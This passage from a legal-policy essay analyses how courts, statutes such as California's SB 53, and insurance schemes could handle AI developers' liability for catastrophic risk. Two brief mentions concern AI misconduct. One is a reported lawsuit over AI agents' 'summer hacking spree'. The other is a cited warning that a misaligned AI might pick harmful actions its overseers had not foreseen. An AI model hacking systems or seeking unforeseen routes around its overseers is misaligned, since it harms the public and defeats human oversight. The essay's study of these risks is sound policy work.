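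In federal court, a statement counts as the company's if an employee made it about a matter within their job while they still worked there. A safety researcher's message about the model they were testing would usually qualify. An estimate the same person gave after resigning would not, and neither would a company lawyer's or accountant's casual guess about extinction. California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company on the subject. A chief executive normally has that authority, but a junior engineer may not.

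Courts generally don't require a party's own statements, such as these, to rest on firsthand knowledge or on a method that would satisfy Rule 702, which stops many experts from testifying. A jury could therefore hear a chief executive's guess but not an expert's more careful one, although a judge could still exclude the executive's guess as unfairly prejudicial. If the executive was only repeating someone else's figure, the developer could also argue that the executive never adopted it.

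These statements are much better evidence of what the company knew than of how large the risk was. The hearsay rule doesn't apply when a plaintiff uses them only to show knowledge, because they don't have to be true for that purpose. Knowledge matters for breach, because a developer has to take known dangers into account, and it matters even more for punitive damages. But running an AI company doesn't make someone's estimate of the risk accurate. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate the danger, since it makes their technology sound powerful, and they have obvious reasons to play it down.

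Public estimates also tend to be about the wrong quantity. Dario Amodei's estimate of 1 in 4 was the chance of AI's future going very badly, whoever builds it. Even if we treat that high figure as the total probability of catastrophe, it only just reaches the worked case's break-even point of 25%, given a 1% share and a 2% reduction.

An internal assessment of the defendant's model is more useful, especially if it compares the model with and without the missing safeguard. If the developer's staff had estimated that the safeguard would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 and managers had skipped it anyway, the company would need to explain why it disbelieved them. A low internal estimate gives the company less protection, because the staff may have been careless in making it.

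If written estimates help plaintiffs, companies may stop writing them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, treat that work as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Requiring the work seems the most direct answer, but a developer can comply with a shallow assessment. Treating the work as evidence of care helps only if courts examine its quality. Otherwise, a company could protect itself with a long document without having measured any risks.

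### When the developer controls the evidence

Courts can also hold a party's silence against it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. In a negligence case, the developer would likewise hold most of the evidence about a model's behavior.

The mildest remedy is to let the jury draw its own conclusions. California's Evidence Code says that if a party offers weak evidence when it could have produced stronger evidence, the jury should view the weak evidence with distrust. An executive's testimony that a safeguard was unnecessary would invite that distrust if the company held back the test logs. Federal courts can go further when a party destroys electronic records, but they can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent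 of them. That rule applies to lost records, so it does not cover a test that nobody ran.

California's highest court came closer to that situation in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw what happened. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or a warning sign, and it had provided neither. The court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that skipped monitoring may have deprived the plaintiff of evidence in the same way. But the motel had already broken a safety law, so the court shifted the burden of proving causation, not breach.

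Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court shifted the burden largely because the manufacturer has the technical evidence. This is a rule of California product liability law, so it would help only if courts treated the AI model as a product.

The European Union has adopted a similar idea for software. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

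Shifting the burden of proof changes the verdict only when the evidence is evenly balanced or too poor to support any figure. If the five experts in the worked case are equally credible, the developer wins on the threshold reading even if it has the burden, and loses on the averaging reading even if the plaintiff has it.

The presumption goes too far in that last situation. If no estimate is usable, a developer that has to prove a precaution was not worthwhile will lose whether the precaution cost $500 million or $5 trillion. A court could avoid this by limiting the presumption to what the missing test would have measured. Suppose the total catastrophe probability is 5%, the system's share is 1%, and a test the developer skipped would have shown whether the safeguard reduced the system's risk by 2% or 20%. The court could presume 20%, which makes the marginal risk reduction 1 in 10,000 and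 puts the developer in breach, whereas 2% would not. This seems a fair penalty for not testing, but the court would still need a source for the 5%, which no test by the developer could have supplied.

### Custom, company policies and statutes

Jurors may find it easier to compare the developer with its competitors than to estimate a probability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If every competitor used a safeguard and the developer did not, the plaintiff could point to the competitors to show that the safeguard was affordable and that informed people thought it worthwhile.

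Custom is less helpful when the whole industry might be careless. The court in the tugboat radio case refused to excuse an owner just because few others had radios. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and competition can push all of them to skip the same precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies, which could make both industry standards and expert testimony less reliable. Custom also reflects the companies' guesses about the risk, so following it will repeat their mistake if those guesses are a thousand times too low.

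California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires large developers to publish their own standards. Its main duties include publishing a safety framework, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill digest published by CalMatters says the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

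Developers still choose most of the content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that developers design their own risk management practices under the law and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in an analysis by the California State Assembly, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to an incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition gives no number for "material", so a court relying on it would still have to decide how small a probability can be material.

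A developer that ignores its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it. An injured person might instead use the violation in a negligence case. In California, violating a statute creates a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. A developer could reply that SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters, not one person's modest loss. The plaintiff would have a stronger argument if the broken promise was specific, such as a commitment to run a particular test before release, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

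Keeping the promises would not clear the developer either. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat complying with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid breach. Legislatures can change this, and California considered tougher rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the state vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and that SB 53 lost liability provisions before it passed.

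Outside audits may become a better way to judge breach. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that California's governor had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. Moses (2026) says in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that one of the new laws, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The criteria for approving auditors are not due until May 2027, so a court hearing a case now could not use the system.

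New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Federal legislation could block enforcement of all three states' laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI, so it might remain enforceable, depending on the bill's final wording.

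### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide breach, because a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In the worked case, the plaintiff would recover for the injury without mentioning catastrophe.

One route is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI qualify and sets out the six factors courts consider:

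- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk
- how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it out
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Several of these factors raise the same dispute about probability. A judge who can't tell whether a precaution lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million may have just as much trouble deciding whether AI development carries a "high degree of risk." But that question is broader, and a judge could answer it without measuring the effect of one precaution. Henson would drop the factors about common use and place because they fit AI poorly, but the ones about danger would remain. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

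Congress dealt with the problem more directly for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, makes plant operators buy insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds one operator's coverage, up to a limit. After a serious enough accident, operators must also give up their usual defenses, so victims need to prove only causation and damages. Henson proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Congress could adopt it without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, though somebody would still have to decide how much insurance to require.

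Under strict liability, the developer has to estimate the risk when it decides which precautions to buy, and it may have little incentive to estimate accurately. Suppose it has $50 billion in assets. A $10 trillion catastrophe can cost it no more than $50 billion, so a $500 million precaution pays for itself only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100, which is higher than any of the five experts' estimates of the probability itself.

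Optimistic developers are a further problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare liability to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. If five developers each believed a different expert in the worked case, the developer with the lowest risk estimate would take the fewest precautions, regardless of which expert was right.

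Some developers might not pay at all. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that a judgment against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce if the developer has few assets where the harm occurs.

### Letting insurers set the price

An insurer that covered the developer would have its own money at stake, so it would have good reason to estimate the risk carefully. It could also offer a lower premium to a developer that took the precaution. But insurers usually cap what they will pay. On a $10 billion policy, a precaution that lowered the risk by 1 in 1,000 would save the insurer an expected $10 million, and a discount based on that saving wouldn't persuade a developer to spend $500 million on the precaution.

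The scenario method that Carpenter and colleagues call "dark speculation" is a way to price disasters that have never happened. The underwriters estimate a frequency and an average loss for each scenario, and the organizers multiply the two and add up the results:

expected annual loss = (frequency × average loss for scenario 1) + (frequency × average loss for scenario 2) + …

A scenario expected once in 10,000 years with a $1 trillion loss adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who counts only past disasters underestimates the expected loss, but they measure the error against the underwriters' total, so the proof shows that the analyst left something out without showing that the underwriters' total is correct. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real catastrophe to check the figures against, and their model assumes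 that the underwriters' errors about the size of a loss average out to zero. If the underwriters all erred in the same direction, adding more scenarios would not correct the error.

A court could still use two parts of the method. Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities should keep vivid stories from inflating the estimates. Underwriters could also price a scenario with and without a particular precaution. In one example, a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway riders, but monitoring the model's use might have alerted the authorities. In the Hand formula, the difference between the two prices would be the expected loss that the precaution avoids.

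Deciding how much to disclose about the scenarios is harder. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions its overseers had not thought of, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private. A judge can seal evidence, but the developer would normally be entitled to see and challenge the scenarios used against it.

Trout would make the government the insurer and have it charge a risk-based fee on large training runs. An agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. By contrast, the government set nuclear operators' fees for its cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so the fee gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely.

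Developers would be tempted to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. The survey would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents chose "above 1 in 1,000" when the group had predicted 15%, those respondents would earn more for that answer. In theory, a person who expects most others to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

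The method is designed to reward honesty, but the experts in the worked case may all be honest already, and the agency would still have to turn their answers into a fee. If the five figures were estimates of the risk from one training run, the fee would be about $22 billion based on their mean and $100 million based on their median. Trout concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay for human extinction, so the fee would have to work by preventing it.

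Both proposals still require a probability estimate, but underwriters or survey respondents would make it instead of jurors. They could make it before anyone was hurt, revise it every year, and use the same questions for every developer. Their mistakes might also do less damage. An error might make a developer's fee 20% too high, whereas a similar error by jurors near the break-even point can reverse a negligence verdict.
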